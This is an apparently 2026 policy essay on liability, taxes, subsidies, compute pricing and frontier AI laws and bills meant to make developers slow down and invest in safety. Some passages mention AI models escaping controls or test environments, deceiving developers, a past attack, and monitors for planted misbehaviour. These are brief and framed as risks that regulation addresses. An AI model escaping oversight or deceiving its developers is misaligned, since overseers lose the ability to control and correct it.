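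With a tax on expected harm, no one needs to hold $1 trillion. The developer could never pay for the disaster, but it could pay $1 billion a year for running the risk. But officials have to know the odds to set the tax. At one in ten thousand the right tax would be $100 million, and at one in a hundred it would be $10 billion. The tax also has to fall when a developer becomes safer, or the developer can reduce it only by leaving the business. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, recommends using liability fully and adding a tax only to make up for harm over which victims might not sue.

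The law can also hold a richer partner, such as a parent company or lender, responsible. In AI, this would give investors and cloud companies a reason to check a developer's precautions before supplying money or computing power. They might also refuse to deal with young companies, which lack long safety records.

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages (payments beyond what the victim lost) for smaller accidents, to make up for damages that could not be collected after a catastrophe. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for companies to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

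In the example, $900 million of the $1 billion in expected harm goes unpaid. Suppose the same carelessness also creates a 5 per cent annual chance of a small accident the company can pay for. If a court added $18 billion to the damages for such an accident, the company would expect to pay the missing $900 million. If the chance of a small accident were only 0.5 per cent, the court would have to add $180 billion, which the company doesn't have. The method therefore needs warning accidents that are much more common than catastrophes. Weil accepts that liability deters too little when a danger comes without warning, and isn't sure that any politically viable policy would do much about such dangers.

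A company might also prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely, for example by blocking the outputs that lead to lawsuits while leaving the underlying fault in the model. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this problem and proposes awarding punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one. That is sensible, but courts would have to answer a question that safety researchers still argue about.

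Heavy penalties for warning accidents also give companies a reason to hide them, so the law would have to punish concealment even more severely. In the United States, the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards much above nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. An $18 billion punitive award for an accident with $10 million in compensation would be 1,800 times the compensation.

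### Paying for safety work

Governments can also pay for caution directly. Research grants suit work that no company can profit from because its rivals could use the results for free. But grants pay for convincing proposals, whether or not the research succeeds. A developer that receives $50 million for safety research may also move $50 million of its own money from safety to capabilities, leaving total safety spending unchanged. Grants to universities, or grants that a company must match with new spending, reduce this problem.

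A government that offers a prize pays only for success and needn't guess who will succeed, but it does need a test that entrants can't cheat. If it offered $1 billion for a monitor that catches 99 per cent of deliberately planted misbehaviour, the winning monitor might still be poor at catching real misbehaviour. A prize can also start a race among safety researchers, and racing can lead to hurried work, as Hill and Stein found among biologists.

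In a purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets a standard. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation used $1.5 billion to guarantee a market for pneumococcal vaccines in poor countries. A government could similarly promise to buy AI services only from developers whose models pass security and monitoring tests. The reward for passing would be only as large as the contract. If the government is a small customer, a developer may ignore the offer, or build one carefully controlled product for officials and sell a different one to everyone else.

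Computing power is another form of public support. Academic safety researchers often can't afford to run large experiments, and free access to a public cluster would let them study models that only companies can study now. The cluster's managers would have to check how people used it, since the same chips can train a more capable model.

### What should computing power cost?

A government can change the price of computing power for developers through taxes, subsidies or cheap access. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model firms that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Higher performance improves a firm's chance of winning, while safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts them all:

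- Performance: p = B × (computing power for performance)^β
- Safety: s = A × (computing power for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

The variable s is the odds against a disaster, so an s of 3 means a 75 per cent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive each kind of work is, and the exponents α and β measure how well each responds to more computing power. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

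Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a firm doubles both parts of its computing budget. Performance rises by 41 per cent. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding disaster fall by 29 per cent, because the extra safety work doesn't fully offset the added danger of a more capable system. If θ is 0.5, those odds rise by 19 per cent. Higher prices for computing power make firms buy less of it. With identical firms, higher prices therefore improve safety when θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example, and reduce it when θ is smaller.

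Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. OpenAI's admission that more capable models are harder to monitor suggests that θ is above zero, but not that it is above α/β. A chip tax meant to improve safety could therefore reduce it.

Subsidies to a single firm are just as hard to get right. In the model, one firm can become almost perfectly safe if its computing power is cheap enough, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend freely on safety. But a smaller subsidy can make matters worse. The near-perfect safety also depends on firms valuing performance only as a way to win, so a leader that wanted better AI for its own sake might keep moving fast. A subsidy large enough to achieve this safety would also leave one company in control of the industry.

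Subsidizing the more careful firm can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose two firms differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. A subsidy to the more worried firm puts pressure on its rival, which takes fewer precautions to keep up, and the worried firm may be unable to make up for the added danger. A subsidy to the less worried firm can be safer, because it relieves the pressure on the firm that reacts more strongly to competition.

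Jensen and colleagues find a similar problem when firms disagree about how difficult safety is. Subsidizing a firm that is only somewhat more careful than its rival often reduces safety, so a government that backed the developer with the slightly better safety record could make AI less safe. Helping the careful firm is the better choice if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy, but this holds reliably only if the losing firm's system can't cause a disaster.

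These results come from computer calculations at selected values, not general proofs. The firms also choose only once and can't enter or leave the race. Jensen and colleagues suggest that future work examine discounts on computing power in return for a promised level of safety. Such discounts might reduce the risk that firms spend the savings on speed, because they would then lose the discount, but someone would have to check that firms kept their promises.

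### Bargains in other industries

American law has often protected an industry from lawsuits when Congress wanted its products. Grey lists protections for airlines after the 11 September 2001 attacks, for gun manufacturers and for businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* adds rocket launches and mobile phone towers. The most useful examples for AI are those where the industry accepted duties in return.

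In the 1950s private insurers would cover a nuclear reactor for only $60 million, far less than a severe accident could cost, and companies were reluctant to build. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy all the private cover available. The government promised to pay the next $500 million, and the act capped total liability at $560 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with a charge that every operator must pay after a large accident at any plant. The total available is now about $16 billion.

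The liability cap encourages companies to build reactors but doesn't reward them for operating carefully, because operators pay nothing for harm above it. Federal licences and inspections therefore have to require the care that liability doesn't encourage. But the shared charge gives each company a financial reason to worry about the others' safety, which may help explain why operators accept inspections by an industry body.

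AI developers could form a similar pool, so that a careless company's accident would also cost its rivals money. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so their pool would cover a much smaller share of the possible harm than one funded by dozens of reactor operators. There is also no way to map what an uncontrolled AI system might reach, whereas engineers can estimate how far radiation would spread from a reactor.

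Congress made a different bargain over vaccines. After lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the market, a 1986 law created a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines. They must apply to the fund before they can sue, but they don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. A tax on each dose pays for the fund. The law protects manufacturers from most lawsuits and requires them and doctors to keep records and report suspected injuries.

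At first the tax was higher for more dangerous vaccines, at $4.56 a dose for the combined vaccine that covered whooping cough and 29 cents for polio. In 1997 Congress replaced these rates with a flat 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents. The flat rate is simpler, but a manufacturer no longer pays less tax for making its vaccine safer, so the reward for safety has to come from licensing or doctors' choices.

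A fund like the one for vaccine injuries could compensate people for ordinary AI accidents without years of litigation. Such a fund suits vaccines because serious injuries are rare, each affects one person, and regulators examine every vaccine before sale. Without similar testing, an AI fund would protect developers while the public still bore the risk. It would also be of little use after a disaster large enough to empty it.

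Under a third bargain, drug companies have since 1992 paid fees that let the Food and Drug Administration hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has worked to deadlines. Reviews became much faster. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals clustered in the weeks before a deadline, and that drugs approved in the last two months before it were more likely to have serious safety problems later.

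The researchers originally estimated that these drugs had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. So few drugs are withdrawn that the true figure could have been anywhere from barely above 1 to more than 25. Agency staff disputed some of the data, and the researchers published corrections. A larger 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Neither study was an experiment, so these drugs may have had more problems partly because they were harder cases.

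The same thing could happen to AI testing. Hassabis's proposed standards body would have up to 30 days to test each model. If models passed automatically when the time ran out, evaluators would have the most reason to rush the models they found hardest to understand. Evaluators could instead be required to give a decision by the deadline, but allowed to answer "not yet" if they gave reasons. That would protect developers from delays caused by inaction without rewarding careless approvals. Fees could pay for enough evaluators to make "not yet" a rare answer.

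### Do safety rules slow innovation?

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, accepts that regulation can reduce a product's benefits and discourage innovation, partly because regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. He wants mandatory testing for frontier AI but faster approval for the medicines it helps to discover, which typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues more broadly that new technologies provoke fear, and that the laws that follow protect established companies and suppress experiments. Dickinson's historical examples, from the printing press to ChatGPT, can show that bad laws have followed new technologies, but not how often good ones have.

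Medical implants provide better evidence that liability can reduce innovation. Around 1990, patients hurt by jaw implants sued the manufacturer, which went bankrupt, and DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won, but it and other suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared implants with other medical devices and found that patenting of implants fell by about a third. Rules that made cloud companies liable for every developer they served could have a similar effect on small AI companies.

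Liability can encourage innovation as well as harm it, because a company can respond by inventing something safer. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers with different liability costs. Companies did more product research as those costs rose from low to moderate levels, and less only when the costs were very high. This suggests that the amount of liability matters more than whether there is any, though nobody knows how high the costs would have to be before AI companies did less research.

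Clear rules can also save companies time. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first medical device of a new kind took about seven months, or 34 per cent, longer to win approval than those that followed it. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay, and approval became faster once the regulator published objective guidelines. Small companies were also less likely to be first, perhaps because they were least able to bear the cost of waiting. A vague duty to make AI "safe" could therefore favour large developers more than a demanding but specific test would.

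The claim that safety wins customers has some support outside AI. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that after Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, scores rose and customers paid more attention to hygiene when choosing where to eat. A trusted grade for AI products might likewise help a hospital or bank buy one without testing it first.

But a diner who chooses a cleaner kitchen protects herself. Shavell shows that when customers know the risks and are the only people a product can hurt, they will pay for the right amount of safety even if the seller isn't liable for harm. When the victims are strangers, customers don't have this reason to pay. A bank will pay extra for an AI system that doesn't lose its clients' money, but probably not for one that is less likely to attack another company's computers.

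## What duties do laws and bills place on developers?

If customers won't pay to protect strangers, a government has to require that protection. By December 2026 the European Union and several American states had passed laws about frontier AI, but Congress had not. Most of these laws make developers write safety plans, test their models and report accidents. Few allow anyone to stop a training run.

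### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models in Europe. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, although companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

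The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require a company to fix a problem. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market, and the company must also consider risks that arise while developing them. But research before a model goes on the market is largely exempt, so a developer that used its best model only to build the next one could avoid most of the duties.

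### The American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. They must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

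The plan must cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model escapes its controls. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of these risks. SB 53 therefore gives officials some information about what happens before release, but no power to stop it.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the law sets a high bar for what counts, usually death, injury or an actual catastrophe, with an exception for some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so a developer could argue that it didn't have to report a similar one.

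In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Both laws help to supply inspectors, but SB 53 doesn't yet require developers to give an inspector access.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but the law lacks the whistleblower protection found in most comparable rules. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law, SB 315, which CalMatters describes as similar to California's.

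The maximum fines differ widely. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, or about ten minutes' revenue. New York allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Fines this small may embarrass a company into publishing a document it could easily write, but they wouldn't make it give up a lead over its rivals.

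### Promises and pressure in Washington

The six companies that signed the White House Accord promised safety controls, outside audits and oversight by a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and a company that broke its promises would not be fined.

Federal officials have nevertheless put considerable pressure on developers. In June President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a system under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House decided to keep the system secret. While designing the system, officials used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days.

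De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but wants officials to publish the thresholds that trigger a review, as they do for encryption and computer chips. Officials could still keep the tests secret. Without published thresholds, a company can't tell whether officials stopped its model because it was dangerous or because the company was out of favour.

The table compares the main rules with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would create the first federal duties:

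| Rule | Reach into training and internal use | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Partial; research before marketing is largely exempt | 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| California's SB 53 | Plans and reports cover internal use; no power to stop training | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | $3 million for a repeated violation |
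| White House Accord | Promised controls and audits; no limit on pace | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Emergency orders could suspend both | $10 million a day for breaking an order |

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties:

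- Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report when releasing it and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A large developer, with at least $1 billion of spending on AI development and more than $50 million of revenue over three years, would also publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly independent audit.
- A very large developer, with at least $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion of revenue, would also have to hire a licensed verifier with access to its unredacted records at any time.

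A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's release, its internal use or its development. The power to suspend development is the bill's main advance on SB 53, because developers race at that stage.

The bill would also require developers to report more incidents. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a developer would have to report a loss of control even if it harmed nobody. As the post interprets the bill, this includes any model that breaks out of a test environment, so the government would probably have heard about the Hugging Face attack.

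The tiers address much of the complaint that safety law crushes small companies. If an audit cost $5 million, three yearly audits would cost a large developer at most 1.5 per cent of what it had spent on AI in that time. But because of the revenue test, a start-up could raise $20 billion, sell almost nothing, keep its best models for internal research and avoid the audit. Officials could still issue it emergency orders, but they would know less about when to use them.

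Another gap is that the responsible official under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could raise the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with fewer operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover that model. California officials must at least review SB 53's definitions every year, according to BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*.

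The bill's standard for acceptable safety would let developers skip worthwhile precautions. Verifiers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion of benefits and $60 billion of expected harm. Two more months of testing would cost $5 billion in lost benefits but cut the expected harm to $10 billion. Waiting would raise the net benefit from $40 billion to $85 billion, but the model would meet the bill's standard without the extra testing. It would be better for verifiers to ask whether further precautions are worth their cost.

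Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objects that the bill lets developers make the first decision about releasing a dangerous model. Verifiers may be a weak check if developers choose and pay them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* argues that competition between verifiers would reward good work, since developers would avoid one known to be slow or incompetent. But developers might also avoid one known to be strict. The bill would let the government revoke a verifier's licence for poor work, but usually only if someone detects it.

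### A federal floor or a ceiling?

The July bill would stop states from imposing new requirements for frontier safety disclosures, audits and incident reports, a restriction known as preemption. Technology companies want it because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on its assumptions about how quickly businesses adopt AI.

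Those 131 laws cover subjects ranging from deepfakes to hiring, and only a few concern frontier safety. If two states' rules differ only in their deadlines, a developer can comply with both by meeting the shorter one. The argument for a single set of rules is stronger when state rules conflict, for example if one state required a company to publish something that another required it to keep secret.

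Preemption also removes a safeguard against slow or weak federal rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan the best federal proposal yet for frontier safety, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). That draft at least limited preemption to three years, while the July bill set no end date.

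On 19 November Trahan outlined a new version that would let stricter state laws survive and add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. She hasn't released the full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Amodei also wants a federal minimum standard. Mowshowitz would accept federal preemption of state laws on matters such as content labels, deepfakes and child safety, but at most very narrowly for frontier models.

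Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump can veto their bills. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Given the majorities Lau and colleagues report, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. A strong federal law in 2027 therefore probably requires either Trump's support or an incident that alarms many Republicans.

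### California's plan

California could act sooner. In November state officials and four outside experts proposed rules much stricter than those in SB 53. Licensed evaluators would test models during training as well as before release, and the state would set minimum safety standards instead of leaving each company to write its own. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further recommendations, including a 48-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents. Officials might also assign evaluators to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told state senators that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers that hire them.

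The proposal that would affect the race most directly covers AI systems that do AI research. Developers would report every three months how they divide their computing power, including the share used by these systems. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state could limit that share if the danger became unacceptable. He warns that the law must define AI research well enough to stop companies from relabelling it as something else.

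A limit on the share of chips used for AI-run research also wouldn't cap the number used. Suppose a company has a million chips and uses 300,000 of them for this research. A limit of 20 per cent would reduce that to 200,000. But if the company doubled its stock of chips, the same limit would allow 400,000, more than it used before the rule. To hold the number at 300,000, the state would have to lower the limit to 15 per cent.

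Under the plan, large developers would have to prove that they can shut their models down in an emergency. Those that publish their models' weights could not do so, because nobody can shut down copies that strangers have downloaded. Read literally, the requirement would prevent the open release of the largest models. Lawmakers could instead require stricter tests before such a release, because the developer has no control afterward.

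These are recommendations, and companies could challenge any resulting laws in court. Wiblin expects them to argue that the rules violate free speech or due process, or that California is regulating conduct beyond its borders. He also notes that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, praised most of the plan but didn't mention the limit on AI-run research.

### Can a law arrive in time?

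Some people in AI safety have given up on legislation because they expect full recursive self-improvement within months. An ordinary California law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. A law can take effect immediately if two thirds of each house vote for it. If the governor calls a special session, a law passed there by a simple majority takes effect about three months after the session ends.

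Newsom wants lawmakers to act before he leaves office. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reports that his administration has already drafted the bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, regard the states as the best hope for fast action. Even if the bills pass, California would still have to hire officials and license evaluators, and Wiblin says there aren't yet enough qualified evaluators to examine every developer in depth. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, large developers would have a year to publish their safety plans.

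Legislators can save time by first giving officials the power to stop dangerous models and setting technical standards later. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that freezing perfect rules in place won't work and that accountable verifiers would keep up better. Relying on verifiers helps with standards that need frequent revision, but it doesn't help if a company can go from the first warning to a much more powerful model before anyone has the authority to intervene.

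### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's essay of 30 November would apply stricter duties to frontier companies and leave smaller ones alone. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out his five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
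- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, in a system resembling bank supervision.
- A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build its successors. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
- Regulators could block models that passed set levels of capability unless safety had improved to match.

The waiting period is meant to "function as a control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction, as quoted by Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. It has little effect while progress is slow. If each generation takes a year to build, a 90-day wait makes the cycle about a quarter longer. The effect grows as AI speeds up the work. Suppose one generation takes 120 days to build, and the next three take 60, 30 and 15 because each model helps to build its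 successor:

| Wait before a model may help build the next | Days until the fourth generation is finished |
|---|---|
| None | 225 |
| 14 days, as at Anthropic now | 267 |
| 60 days | 405 |
| 90 days | 495 |

A 90-day wait would limit developers to about four generations of models a year, however fast the models became, and would give people that long to study each one. But the example overstates the delay, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

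The rule would also need a definition of "much more capable". If the wait applied only to improvements of 10 per cent or more, a developer could make several improvements of 9 per cent each and never wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period. They would also have to stop rivals from buying access to the new model and using it for their own research.

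### When a rule binds every rival

A company that waits 90 days alone could lose its whole lead, but if all its rivals must wait too, their order need not change. Some Anthropic employees have asked whether the company should stop training better models even if its competitors continue. Amodei rejected the idea, according to a *New York Times* essay by Jasmine Sun that Hashim and colleagues quote. A law that also bound competitors would let him support a slower pace without Anthropic having to stop alone.

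The penalty has to be large enough to change what companies do. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer whose rival races gets 45 by racing and 15 by holding back. If racing brings an expected penalty of more than 30, holding back is better whatever the rival does, and both developers get 60. If inspectors catch only half of violators, the penalty itself must be more than 60. A $1 million fine would achieve nothing here, but a power to stop the offending training run might achieve a lot, because it would take away the lead the company broke the rule to get.

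American law can bind foreign developers only if they do business in the United States, and even then inspectors may not be able to visit their data centres. A waiting period for domestic companies would therefore reduce the American lead over China.

### Who writes the rules?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Freedom Bunker reported a similar concern from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He thinks that rules that only the richest developers can afford to follow would let those developers shut out everyone else.

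The history of SB 53 doesn't fit a simple version of the charge that safety duties are mainly a way to keep newcomers out. If they were, more of the established companies should have welcomed the law. Anthropic supported it, but Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI lobbied against it, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025).

Developers may gain more by limiting how strict the rules can become. OpenAI later proposed making the California, New York and Illinois laws national and barring states from going further, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Such a law would require developers to do roughly what they already do, while protecting them from stricter state rules. Lawmakers who fear regulatory capture should therefore look hardest at preemption and at who chooses the evaluators. Exempting small companies,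 as Amodei proposes, removes much of the reason to fear that compliance costs will shut them out.

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. A president could use that power to punish a company he disliked or to help a friend's company catch up. The 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's models makes this a realistic concern. But the shutdown happened without a frontier AI law, so refusing to pass one doesn't deny officials that power.

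A statute can restrict that power. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a new finding of danger. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the developer could appeal to a federal court. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an order in California would take effect immediately, but officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and a judge could suspend the order.

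These limits suit emergencies better than decisions about the industry's pace. A court can examine whether one model is about to cause a catastrophe. But how fast the whole industry should go depends on how people weigh earlier cures against a lower risk of disaster, and engineers and judges have no special authority on that. An elected legislature could decide how much risk is acceptable and leave a specialist agency to work out which capabilities and safeguards meet that standard. Developers would supply evidence but wouldn't make the decision.

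### Is pacing enough?

People who want to halt AI development think all these proposals are too weak. In the example above, 90-day waits add about nine months over four generations, which is less than the one or two extra years that Amodei hopes for. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher quoted by Hashim and colleagues, sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the present path. If he is right, a waiting period that begins in 2028 could come too late to add any time.

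Amodei's fifth principle could make up the difference, because regulators could block more capable models while safety lagged behind. This would amount to a halt if safety research made no progress, but it would barely slow developers if regulators set the thresholds high or accepted weak evidence of safety. Amodei proposes no figures for the thresholds, so legislators could vote for his principle with some expecting a brief delay and others a ban.
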